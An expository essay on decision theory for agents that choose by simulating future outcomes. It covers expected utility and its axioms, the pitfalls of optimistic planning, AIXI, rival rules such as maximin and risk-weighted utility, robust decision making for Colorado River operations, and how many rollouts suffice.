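# Decision theory for an agent that simulates the consequences of its options

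## What it means to choose by simulating possible futures

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its choices will lead to. The agent, which may be a person, a company or a computer program, can simulate each available action many times using a model of the world and compare the resulting futures. People do something like this whenever they ask "what if?", though Icard, Cushman and Knobe point out in *On the instrumental value of hypothetical and counterfactual thought* that they mostly ask it about actions they already think well of. The agent also needs a rule for choosing an action based on the simulated futures, and some rules that look natural are bad.

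### The parts of the agent

An option is an action the agent can take at the moment of choice. An outcome is one complete way things may turn out, in every respect the agent cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of someone deciding whether to bring an umbrella on a long walk. There are two options and three outcomes: the walker ends up dry with free hands, dry but carrying an umbrella, or wet. If the chance of rain is 0.6, leaving the umbrella at home gives a 0.6 chance of getting wet and a 0.4 chance of staying dry with free hands. A probability distribution over outcomes, such as this one, is called a prospect.

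Utility is a number for how good an outcome is. The expected utility of an option is the average of its outcomes' utilities, with each outcome counting in proportion to its probability:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes option A. Suppose getting wet has utility 0, carrying the umbrella 5, and walking dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella is then worth 5 and leaving it 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, their order is the same, but taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The decision therefore depends on the gaps between utilities as well as the ranking of outcomes. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, never changes which option has the highest expected utility,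 so the choice of unit and zero point doesn't matter.

A simulator is a model that takes a situation and an action and draws a possible next situation at random. For the walker, it might be a weather model that takes the sky at two o'clock and draws a sky for three o'clock. In *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, Tolpin (2026) writes the simulator as a function called STEP, which a planning program calls repeatedly, passing in each result with the next action. A rollout is one chain of these draws from the present to a chosen end point, such as an afternoon in which the rain starts at half past five. The horizon is the number of steps ahead that the agent simulates. If the walker's horizon is three hours and the rain comes in the fourth, no rollout contains rain and the umbrella seems useless.

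Most rollouts involve more than one action, and a policy supplies the later ones. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in every situation it may meet, for example "turn back if it starts to rain before the bridge, and otherwise keep going". *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) distinguishes a policy from a plan, which is a fixed sequence of actions, such as "walk for four hours whatever happens". In the paper's tests on a maze with random transitions, policies did better than plans because plans cannot react to what happens along the way.

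### The best future and the best option

Suppose an agent has run 1,000 rollouts of each of two options. Option X gave a utility of 100 in one rollout and 0 in the other 999. Option Y gave 50 in 900 rollouts and 0 in the other 100. An agent that picks the option with the best single outcome will choose X. But X averages 100/1,000 = 0.1, while Y averages 45,000/1,000 = 45. Y is therefore far better by expected utility, though using that standard needs its own defence.

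The agent mistakenly treats chance as something it can control. In the future where X yielded 100, the agent took X and then a one-in-a-thousand event turned out in its favor, but the agent can repeat only its choice of X.

More computing power makes this worse. With 100 rollouts of X, the agent has just under a 10% chance of ever seeing the value 100, so it will probably choose Y, though for a poor reason. The chance rises to about 63% with 1,000 rollouts and to above 99% with 5,000. This problem is therefore separate from sampling error, which shrinks with more rollouts.

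Some planning programs have made this mistake. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a planner that discards all probabilities. The version that won an international competition in 2004 kept only the most likely result of each action. A later version turned every possible result into a separate action, so the planner could in effect choose whichever result suited its plan. On the problems of the 2006 competition, this version outperformed all the official entrants. In many of those problems the chosen result was also the likely one, and after a bad result the program planned again from its new position. Both versions failed on most trials of several problems in which a bad result led to a dead end, although on one such problem, with exploding blocks, the later version was the only planner to succeed at all. Looking for the best future therefore does little harm when good luck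 is common and failure wastes only time, but neither condition holds for X. *Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning with Uncertainty and Risk Awareness* (2024), a robotics paper, identifies the same mistake and suggests a penalty on improbable results.

A less obvious form of the mistake arises in planning as inference, where the agent assumes that it will succeed and then infers which actions it must have taken. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, works through the standard construction, in which the probability of "success" grows exponentially with reward. The agent values an option at the logarithm of the average of e^reward, when it should use the average reward. This gives ln(0.999 + 0.001 × e^100), or about 93.1, for X and about 49.9 for Y. The agent again prefers X, because one very good outcome dominates the average even though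 that outcome is very unlikely. Nuijten and colleagues call this optimistic inference.

The error also depends on the unit of reward. If every payoff is divided by 100, X is worth about 0.002 and Y about 0.46, so Y ranks higher. This rescaling cannot change which option has the higher expected utility. In *What type of inference is planning?*, Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) make the scale explicit as a risk parameter. As the parameter shrinks towards zero, the agent returns to maximising expected reward, and above zero it seeks risk. They conclude that the earlier kinds of inference suit planning only where the environment has little randomness.

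Learning from past successes has the same problem. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) study programs that imitate the actions that went with a desired score in past data. In their example, one action always scores 1, and a gamble sometimes scores 1 but averages −2.5. A program that aims for a score of 1 gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, no matter how much data it has.

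Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, explains that copying the actions of successful runs "cannot re-create the luck" that went with them. He also proves that exact imitation of successes never lowers the success rate. When it fails, it leaves the agent's behavior almost unchanged. For example, an agent that picks at random between options with success rates of 0.495 and 0.505 improves only from 0.5 to 0.50005.

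That guarantee covers only the success rate, as X and Y show. Suppose an agent starts by tossing a fair coin to choose between them, and "success" means getting 100. Only X ever pays 100, so imitation leads the agent to take X every time. Its success rate doubles from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000, but its average payoff drops from 22.55 to 0.1. Russo warns of this risk when people define success as a return above some threshold. If "success" means getting anything at all, imitation leads the agent to take Y about 99.9% of the time.

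### What the agent controls and what it samples

*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) discusses a case much like that of X and Y (100 with probability 0.01 against a certain 10). Its remedy is that the agent should maximise over what it controls and take expectations over what it does not. Levine's correction to planning as inference follows the same principle. He holds the world's transition probabilities fixed, so that assuming success can change the agent's beliefs about its own actions but not about how the world responds to them.

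The textbook section *One-Off Decisions* distinguishes in its notation between random variables, which have probability distributions, and decision variables, which have none because the agent sets their values. Its example is a delivery robot that can go the short way or the long way, with or without protective pads, and may fall down the stairs.

| Option | Chance of accident | Utility if no accident | Utility if accident | Expected utility |
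|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short way, pads | 0.2 | 95 | 35 | 83 |
| Short way, no pads | 0.2 | 100 | 3 | 80.6 |
| Long way, no pads | 0.01 | 80 | 0 | 79.2 |
| Long way, pads | 0.01 | 75 | 30 | 74.55 |

The best single future, which scores 100, comes from taking the short way without pads, but the best option is the short way with pads. Choosing the route without pads for the sake of that future loses only 2.4 points on average, because the future is also the most likely result of that choice. The robot can influence accidents by taking the long way, which cuts their probability from 0.2 to 0.01. Once it has chosen a route, chance determines whether it falls.

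A simulated agent must also choose before it learns how chance events turn out, as the real agent does. Suppose an agent can take a sure 6 or a bet that pays 10 if it calls a coin toss correctly. If it simulates each future by first drawing how the coin lands and then planning its call with that result known, it will call correctly in every rollout, value the bet at 10 and turn down the 6, although the bet is worth 5. The agent averages over chance correctly, but it lets its simulated self act on information that it won't have when it makes the real choice. Hindsight optimisation works this way, and Yoon and colleagues note that it underestimates the true distance to the goal. It can still be a useful shortcut. In *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight*, Yoon, Fern and colleagues (2008) built a planner on it that beat FF-Replan on many problems, and they also give examples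 where it goes wrong.

### AIXI, the idealised case

AIXI is an idealised agent, due to the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, that applies this rule to every future a computer program could generate. It acts, receives an observation and a reward, and acts again. It does not know what kind of world it is in, and assumes only that some program produces what it sees. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write its choice at time t as

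$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{o_t r_t} \cdots \max_{a_{t+m}} \sum_{o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} \left[ r_t + \cdots + r_{t+m} \right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_{t+m})\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The letters a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, q is a program, ℓ(q) is its length in bits, and U is a universal computer, one that can run any program. The last sum covers every program that, given the agent's actions, would output exactly the observations and rewards received so far, followed by those of the future being considered. Each program adds 2 to the power of minus its length, so a 10-bit program adds 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about a millionth. The total is the weight of that future, so worlds with short descriptions get more weight. The square bracket holds the future's total reward, up to a horizon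 set by m. To its left, maxima and sums alternate. The agent takes the maximum over its own actions and the weighted sum over the world's responses, which is why AIXI is not misled by options like X.

AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over all computable worlds, with simpler worlds given more weight. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes explicit that someone still has to supply the horizon or a discount factor (a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay).

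No computer can run AIXI, which Hutter (2003) calls its "major drawback" in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. The agent could never finish sorting the programs that fit its experience from those that do not, because some programs never stop running and no general procedure can identify them, as *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) explains. The best computability result, from *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), is for a version that accepts any action within a small margin of the best. That version is limit-computable, which means a program can keep revising its answer and will eventually stop changing it, but there is no way to tell when it has. Hutter's substitute, AIXItl, limits the length and running time of the programs.

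### Three kinds of limit

Even setting uncomputability aside, evaluating the alternating maxima and sums takes a lot of computation. With two actions and ten possible observation-reward pairs at each step, a ten-step horizon contains 20^10 futures, or about ten trillion. The agent built by Veness and colleagues therefore samples futures, as any practical agent must. Because a sampling agent simulates only some of the futures, its averages contain some error and may miss events as rare as X's payoff altogether. Running more simulations will reduce this error.

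More simulations help an agent estimate a prospect's expected utility only if that expected utility exists. Veness and colleagues assume bounded rewards and a finite horizon, which together guarantee that every expected value exists. Without such assumptions, a prospect can have infinitely many outcomes whose utilities grow as fast as their probabilities shrink, and the sum that defines its expected utility may not converge to a finite number. The agent can still average its rollouts, but the averages then have no true value to approach.

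The remaining limit is that the simulator may have to model other agents like the one using it, or that agent's own later choices. AIXI considers only computable worlds and is not itself computable, so the worlds it considers may not include one with a second AIXI. Computable agents have a related difficulty. A driver who picks a lane by predicting the other drivers has to predict people who are predicting the driver, and an agent that looks several moves ahead has to predict its own later choices. Those choices are hard to classify as either controlled or sampled, because the agent will control them when the time comes but can only forecast them now.

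## Why average the simulated futures, and what else could be done with them

Suppose an agent has simulated three options and found that chance can turn out in four equally likely ways. The numbers in the table are utilities.

| Option | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Future 4 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 7.5 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

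A has the higher expected utility, but B guarantees 6, and A leaves the agent with nothing a quarter of the time. The agent therefore needs a reason to care more about the average than about the guarantee. Decision theorists have defended using the average with theorems about consistent preferences and an argument about the long run.

### Four premises about preference

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem that derives averaging from an agent's preferences between prospects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists its four premises. Below, L ≿ M means that the agent likes prospect L at least as much as prospect M, and {L, p; M, 1 − p} is a prospect that yields L with probability p and M otherwise.

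Completeness requires that L ≿ M or M ≿ L for any two prospects L and M, so the agent can always compare them. But someone choosing between the army and the priesthood may prefer neither without being indifferent. If they were indifferent, a slightly higher army salary would make them prefer the army, and it may not. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, calls completeness the most questionable condition in decision theory. An agent without it can apply a set of utility functions to the same rollouts and reject any option that some other option beats on every function. Often several options will remain, and the agent then has no rule for choosing among them.

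Transitivity requires that if L ≿ M and M ≿ N, then L ≿ N, which rules out cycles. An agent that preferred L to M, M to N and N to L would pay a little for each swap and end up with its original option and less money. The best-known counterexample is Warren Quinn's self-torturer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. A man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each step up adds an electric shock too small to notice and earns him $10,000, and he can never turn the dial down. At every setting he prefers one more step, yet he would rather be at 0 than in agony at 1,000 with $10 million. Simulating the whole sequence would let him pick a sensible stopping point, but once there he would have to refuse a step he prefers to take.

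Continuity requires that if L ≿ M ≿ N, some probability p makes the agent indifferent between M and {L, p; N, 1 − p}. However good or bad an outcome is, other outcomes can then outweigh a small enough probability of it. Someone who thinks eternal life infinitely valuable, as in Pascal's Wager, will reject this. So will someone who says that no chance of death, however small, is worth taking for a dollar, though people take such chances whenever they cross a road to save a dollar. If an agent gave one outcome absolute priority, that outcome would have to determine nearly every choice, since almost any action changes its probability slightly.

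Independence requires that L ≿ M exactly when {L, p; N, 1 − p} ≿ {M, p; N, 1 − p}, for any N and any p above 0. The agent's preference between L and M cannot depend on what would have happened otherwise. This premise does most of the work in the argument for averaging, and the economist Maurice Allais attacked it in 1953 with a pair of choices. They are easiest to see as a lottery with 100 tickets:

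| Prospect | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| Q | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| R | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| S | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Most people prefer P to Q, and S to R. P and Q differ only on tickets 1 to 11, where R matches P and S matches Q. Preferring P to Q means that 0.1 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u($0) is greater than 0.11 × u($1 million). Preferring S to R means that it is smaller, so no utility function allows both preferences.

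One way to defend independence is to redescribe the outcomes. Ticket 1 in R then yields "nothing, and regret at having passed up a sure million", which is worse than the plain nothing in P. But if the description of an outcome can include anything an agent might care about, no pattern of choice can violate the axiom.

A better defence uses choices made in stages. Suppose the agent learns that the winning ticket is not among tickets 12 to 100, and only then chooses. In both pairs it now faces the same decision, between a sure million and a 10 in 11 chance of five million. An agent that simulates forward from the present will generate the same futures in both cases and make the same choice. If it has the common preferences, that choice will go against what it wanted beforehand in one of the two cases. It could stick to its earlier plan, but then its choice would depend on futures that can no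 longer happen. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond proved more generally that agents that don't maximise expected utility are either inconsistent over time or care about something besides consequences. Allais's supporters can accept the second description, and it's not obvious that this is a problem for them.

### What the theorem proves

Given the four premises, there is a utility function whose average ranks prospects exactly as the agent does, and it is unique apart from the choice of unit and zero point. To construct it for a finite set of outcomes, we start with the best and the worst. Continuity implies that every other outcome is exactly as good as some gamble that gives the best with probability p and the worst otherwise, and we use p as that outcome's utility. Independence implies that the agent can replace each outcome in a prospect with its matching gamble. The prospect then reduces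 to a single chance of getting the best outcome, and that chance is the average of the utilities. For the walker, utilities of 0 for getting wet, 5 for carrying the umbrella and 10 for walking dry with free hands mean that carrying the umbrella is exactly as good as an even chance of the other two.

The theorem therefore justifies averaging a score only if the score already expresses how the agent trades outcomes against probabilities. A reward scale that someone else wrote down may not do that. For example, if the payoffs of A, B and C were pounds, and the agent's utility were the square root of the amount, the expected utilities would be about 2.37, 2.45 and 1.32. The agent would then maximise expected utility by choosing B, even though A has the highest average payoff.

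The proof also covers only prospects with finitely many outcomes. The essay *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* gives an example of an agent that satisfies all four axioms but does not average. The agent can be indifferent between all outcomes, and so between all finite prospects, yet strictly prefer one prospect with infinitely many outcomes. Extending the averaging rule to every infinite prospect requires a further assumption and works only if utility is bounded.

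### Where the probabilities come from

Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as given, but the statistician Leonard Savage derived them from preferences in 1954. In his theory the agent chooses among acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. The agent counts rain as more likely than snow if it would rather bet on rain than on snow for the same prize. Savage proved that preferences satisfying his axioms fix exactly one probability function, together with a utility function that is unique except for its unit and zero point. On this account, the probabilities in an agent's simulator need no basis beyond the bets the agent is willing to make.

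The theorem requires preferences over acts that nobody could perform. For every outcome, there must be an act that produces it in all states. If one outcome is bliss for everyone, some act must produce it even in the states where a meteor wipes out the human race.

Savage's counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle: if two acts give the same results outside some event, the agent's preference between them depends only on what they give inside it. The standard objection is Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example of an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather win $100 on red than on black, which suggests they think black is less likely than red. They would also rather win $100 on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests the opposite. No single probability for black fits both preferences.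 A simulator that draws balls from this urn has to use some probability for black, so an agent that averages its rollouts can't choose as most people do in both cases.

Savage's last axiom implies that utility must be bounded, a consequence he did not foresee. Under the axiom, roughly, an act is at least as good as another if it is better than every outcome the other might give. If utility is unbounded, there can be an act g that is better than every one of its own possible outcomes. An act g′ that improves g slightly in one event is better than g. But g is still better than every outcome of g′, so by the axiom g is at least as good as g′, which is a contradiction. Wakker attributes the problem to completeness, Savage's requirement that the agent rank every act, including acts like g. By relaxing only that requirement, Wakker proves a version of the theorem that permits unbounded utility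 for acts whose expected utility is finite.

### The long run

The older argument for averaging is that it does better over many repetitions. If the agent chooses between A and B once, A does better with probability 0.75. The total from A exceeds the total from B with probability 0.78 over ten independent repetitions, and with probability 0.999 over a hundred. By the law of large numbers, the average payoff per trial will almost certainly be close to the expected utility over many trials.

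A simulating agent repeats the rollouts thousands of times but makes the choice only once, so the repetition doesn't make this argument any stronger. The law of large numbers shows that averaging rollouts is a good way to measure expected utility, but it doesn't show that expected utility is worth maximising. The agent that takes A will live through one future, and it doesn't receive 7.5 in any of the four.

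The argument also assumes that the trials are independent. If the simulator underestimates the chance of Future 4, it makes the same mistake every time, and the errors don't cancel. The value of one payoff can also depend on the others, since winning $10 million over ten games is not worth ten times as much as winning $1 million in one. Even over a very long run, a good average is only highly probable, so the argument assumes that an agent should act on high probabilities, which is part of what it was meant to establish.

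A defender of averaging can reply that an agent makes many different choices over its life, and that averaging does well across them even if no choice recurs. This is a fair reply when the stakes are small, but it fails for a choice large enough to outweigh the rest, such as whom to marry or whether to have a dangerous operation. The case for averaging in those choices depends on the axioms.

### Other rules for the same futures

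Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is best, so it picks B. It ignores all other outcomes. If A yielded 1,000 in each of its three good futures, maximin would still choose B. When the agent samples futures, maximin also has the opposite bias to choosing by the best single future. The worst result found for an option can fall but never rise as the agent runs more rollouts, so an option may be rejected only because the agent examined it more thoroughly.

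Minimax regret compares each option's payoff with the best payoff available in the same future. In Future 1 the best payoff is 28, so choosing A gives a regret of 18. The agent then picks the option whose largest regret across the futures is smallest.

| Option | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Future 4 | Largest regret | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 18 | 6 |
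| B | 22 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 22 | 7.5 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6.5 |

An agent that minimises its largest regret picks C, which yields nothing three times out of four. If it minimised its average regret instead, it would pick A, as expected utility does. Those two rules always agree, because each option's average regret is the same number minus that option's average utility. Minimising the largest regret can therefore give a different choice from expected utility because it depends on the largest regret rather than the average.

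An agent using minimax regret can also change its choice when it gains an option that it will not take. If option D yields 22 in Future 2 and 0 in the other futures, the largest regrets become 18 for A, 22 for B, 22 for C and 28 for D. The agent then switches from C to A, although it has learned nothing new about either.

Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means settling for an option that is good enough. Applied to simulated futures, it can mean choosing the option that most often reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 5 the agent takes B, which always reaches it, with a threshold of 8 it takes A, and with a threshold of 20 it takes C. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) proposes a rule of this kind, "robust satisficing", as a standard of rational choice when the probabilities are too uncertain to use. If the four futures are equally likely,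 however, the rule is the same as maximizing expected utility on a cruder scale, where every outcome that reaches the threshold counts as 1 and every other outcome counts as 0.

Simon had a different reason for satisficing, which was to save effort. His agent looks at options one at a time and stops at the first that meets its aspirations. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, point out that this reason does not apply to an agent that already knows all its options and their results.

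Risk-weighted expected utility, which the philosopher Lara Buchak defended in 2013, keeps both the utilities and the probabilities but changes how they combine. List an option's utilities from worst to best as u₁ to uₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting at least uᵢ. Then

$$REU = u_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r(P_i)\,(u_i - u_{i-1})$$

The agent starts from the guaranteed minimum and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of getting it. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent gives less weight to improvements it is unlikely to get. A is then worth 0.5625 × 10 ≈ 5.6, B is worth 6, and C is worth 0.0625 × 28 = 1.75, so the agent takes B.

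The same function accounts for Allais's choices. Suppose $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. With r(p) = p², P is worth 0.02 and Q 0.0121, while R is worth 0.9901 and S 1. The agent prefers P to Q and S to R, as most people do.

Expected utility theory can represent caution only as a utility function that flattens out. Buchak's supporters object that this treats two kinds of people as the same. One person takes a sure cup of coffee over an even chance of two cups or none because a second cup would do nothing for them. Another makes the same choice because they want to be certain of one cup, though they would enjoy a second just as much as the first. A utility function that flattens out also implies odd choices about money. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that an expected-utility maximiser that would refuse, at every level of wealth, an even chance of losing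 $100 or gaining $110 must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all.

Risk-weighted utility is the most serious rival to averaging, because it uses everything the simulations provide and describes a kind of caution that many people think reasonable. But it gives up independence, so an agent that follows it may want to abandon its own plans partway through, as in the staged version of Allais's lottery, and may turn down free information.

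### Planning without probabilities

Maximin and minimax regret don't use the probabilities of the futures, so they appeal to planners who doubt they can assign any. In the RAND book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) use the term deep uncertainty for situations in which the people involved do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. They propose a method called robust decision making, in which a computer generates hundreds to millions of futures. Planners look for a strategy with small regret across a wide range of these futures, then repeatedly search for futures in which it does badly and redesign it.

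Their demonstration used a simple model of population, economic growth and pollution over the twenty-first century. One candidate policy, No Increase, stopped emissions per unit of output from rising and looked good at first. A search from 500 random starting points then found a future in which cutting pollution in poorer countries cost about ten times as much as in the past and the policy severely damaged their economies. The team replaced it with Safety Valve, which relaxes the target whenever the yearly cost goes above 1% of output. Safety Valve had high regret (more than 2 percentage points on the study's measure of human welfare) in only 51 of 2,278 futures.

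In January 2026 the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the Colorado River's large dams, published a draft plan that applies this approach to operating Lake Powell and Lake Mead after 2026. The Bureau expects the river to get drier but finds no scientific consensus on how likely any particular future flow is, so it calls its analysis non-probabilistic. It tests each way of operating the reservoirs on 400 simulated sequences of river flow to find the conditions under which each performs acceptably and those under which it fails.

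The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) describes how the 400 sequences were chosen. Half are complete sets based on recent river records, climate models and a long-term drying trend. For the other half, an algorithm repeatedly picked the sequence most unlike those already chosen, drawing on reconstructions of a sixteenth-century drought and on older climate projections. Average flow in the final set ranges from about 8 to 20 million acre-feet a year, compared with 14.6 million since 1906 and 12.4 million since 2000. The Bureau's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations DEIS* (2026) concludes that in critically dry futures even unprecedented cuts in water deliveries may not stabilise the reservoirs. RiverWare (2026), the website of the simulation software, describes the same test on 400 sequences for the final version of the plan.

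### The expected-utility reply

Preferring a strategy because it succeeds in more of the simulated futures amounts to treating those futures as equally likely. Mogensen and Thorstad trace this point to a 1972 operations research paper, which noted that counting acceptable futures gives the same answer as maximising expected utility with equal probabilities and a utility of 1 for "acceptable" and 0 for anything else. Equal weights would be hard to defend in the Colorado study, because the agency first removed 996 of 5,600 candidate sequences whose flows were too high to be credible, then used an algorithm that picked sequences for being unusual. The share of the 400 futures in which a policy succeeds therefore depends partly on how the agency assembled the set. That makes the share a poor guide to how often the policy will fail, though the set is still useful for finding out what makes it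 fail.

Planners can instead count probability distributions, and prefer the strategy that does well enough on the largest share of the distributions consistent with their evidence. Savage also had an answer to this. If an agent gives equal weight to a 0.2 chance of rain and a 0.6 chance, the two average to 0.4, so the agent has a single probability after all. Mogensen and Thorstad think planners may be able to reject this averaging, because the weights need not represent how likely each distribution is to be correct. If the evidence is vague, perhaps no distribution is correct. They think counting futures is much harder to defend this way, since exactly one future will happen.

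They also give a reason to count the cases where a policy is good enough instead of those where it is best. Suppose a carbon tax combined with subsidies is best under 60% of the distributions and a tax alone is best under the other 40%. If planners split the combined policy into two similar versions, each may be best under only 30%, so the tax alone wins. This doesn't happen if every policy that does well enough under a distribution is counted. This is a good argument against counting first places, but it doesn't apply to expected utility, which takes account of how well each policy does and not only which comes first.

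On climate policy, the philosopher John Broome advises keeping to expected value: "do your best with probabilities and values". The usual objection is that the policy that looks best on a rough guess may be disastrous if the guess is wrong. This is a strong objection to planning for a single forecast, which is often what Lempert and colleagues have in mind. It is a weaker objection to averaging over many futures, because the average includes the disasters as well as the benefits of being able to adjust, as a strategy like Safety Valve can. The objection still applies if the weights are badly wrong, or if the people who must agree on a policy will never agree on the weights.

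The RAND study still turns to probabilities at the end. Lempert and colleagues found that planners should give up Safety Valve for the strategy that does best in the 51 bad futures only if each of those futures is nearly ten times as likely as each of the others. That would raise the combined probability of the 51 from about 2%, under equal weights, to about 19%. Planners who choose Safety Valve over that alternative to keep expected regret low are therefore implicitly assuming that the combined probability is below roughly 19%. They can make that judgment without settling the probabilities of all 2,278 futures, and people who disagree about most of those probabilities may still agree that 19% is too high.

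## How many simulations are enough

An agent that averages its rollouts only ever has an estimate of each option's expected utility, and a second batch of rollouts would give a slightly different estimate. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits how far off the average is likely to be:

$$P\left(|\bar{u}_n - EU| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

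Here n is the number of independent rollouts, ū is their average and ε is the margin of error. An agent with K options needs all K averages to be accurate. The chance that at least one misses by ε or more is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, which is at most 2K times e^(−2nε²). To keep that below a chosen risk δ, the agent needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

rollouts of each option. For ten options, with ε and δ both 0.05, this gives 1,199 rollouts per option, or 11,990 in all. With a probability of at least 95%, every average is then within 0.05 of the truth. The agent may still pick the wrong option, since the winner's average may be 0.05 too high (winners' averages do tend to be too high) and the best option's 0.05 too low. But it will lose at most 0.1 by doing so.

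Greater precision increases the number of rollouts most. Halving ε to 0.025 raises it to 4,794 per option, whereas cutting the risk from 5% to 0.1% raises it only to 1,981, and going from ten options to a thousand raises it to 2,120. Far fewer rollouts are needed when the options' expected utilities are far apart. For example, if X pays 100 with probability 0.001 and Y pays 50 with probability 0.9, their expected utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 are 0.001 and 0.45, and 44 rollouts of each are enough to pick Y with 95% confidence.

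The number of rollouts the formula requires does not depend on how many outcomes are possible, so a weather model with ten possible skies needs as many as one with infinitely many. After 1,199 draws the agent will know almost nothing about the probability of any particular sky, but it needs only the average utility. The number of rollouts does depend on the range of utility. If utility runs from 0 to M instead of from 0 to 1, the same absolute error takes M² times as many rollouts, and if utility is unbounded the formula gives no finite number.

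The guarantee also concerns expected utility under the simulator, which may differ from the real expected utility. Suppose the walker's weather model puts the chance of rain at 0.4 when it is really 0.6. Under the model, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 6, against 5 for taking it, and extra rollouts will only make the walker more confident in the wrong choice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists reliance on accurate simulators among the main limits on what sampling methods have achieved.

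### Plans of several steps

The figure of 1,199 assumes that every rollout of an option follows a fixed policy after the first action. If the later actions are random, the average approaches the value of taking the option and then acting randomly. But the agent wants to know what the option is worth if it chooses well afterward, and it hasn't yet worked out how to do that.

*A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) solves this by sampling a tree of futures. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk) has an example small enough to work through. Someone on a bare beach can dig a moat, which succeeds half the time, or build a sand castle, which succeeds half the time if there is a moat and a quarter of the time if there isn't. Suppose there is time for two actions and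 a castle is worth 1.

The agent first calls the simulator a fixed number of times, C, for each action. C is called the width of the tree. Suppose C is four, and building gives one castle and three bare beaches, while digging gives two moats and two bare beaches. From each of these situations, the agent again tries each action four times. If there were more steps, it would continue like this down to the horizon.

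It then works backwards from the end. Suppose that on a bare beach with one action left, building succeeds in one sample out of four, so the situation is worth 0.25. Behind a moat, building succeeds in two out of four, so that situation is worth 0.5. Building first is therefore worth (1 + 3 × 0.25)/4 = 0.4375 and digging first is worth (2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25)/4 = 0.375, so the agent should build first. The samples in this example match the true probabilities exactly. Four draws usually won't, and because the two options are so close in value, a width of four would often give the wrong answer.

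In general, the estimated value of a situation s with h steps left is

$$\hat{V}_h(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma\,\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} \hat{V}_{h-1}(s_i) \right]$$

where R(s, a) is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor, s₁ to s_C are the sampled next situations, and the value with no steps left is 0. As in AIXI's formula, the agent maximises over its own actions and averages over chance, but here it averages over a sample.

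Each level of the tree adds some sampling error, say λ, to the error from the level below, and discounting then shrinks the total. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total sampling error never exceeds 9λ, however deep the tree. Kearns and colleagues use this to prove that the width needed for a near-optimal choice does not depend on the number of states. This holds even if the tree covers a vanishing fraction of the possible futures, of which there may be infinitely many.

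The number of branches grows exponentially with depth. With k actions and C samples of each action at every step, the tree has (kC)^H branches at horizon H, so two actions with ten samples each make about 10^13 branches over ten steps. Sampling doesn't reduce the number of branches if chance has only ten possible results at each step. It helps when chance has thousands of possible results or infinitely many, because the sampled tree doesn't grow with the number of possible results.

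The agent can avoid some of this computation by merging branches that reach the same situation at the same depth, and by sampling less at deeper levels, where discounting makes errors matter less. One such scheme cuts the running time to about its square root. Sampling is usually unnecessary if the whole problem is small enough to solve exactly. In Rawat's simulations, exact calculation generally did as well as sampling or better.

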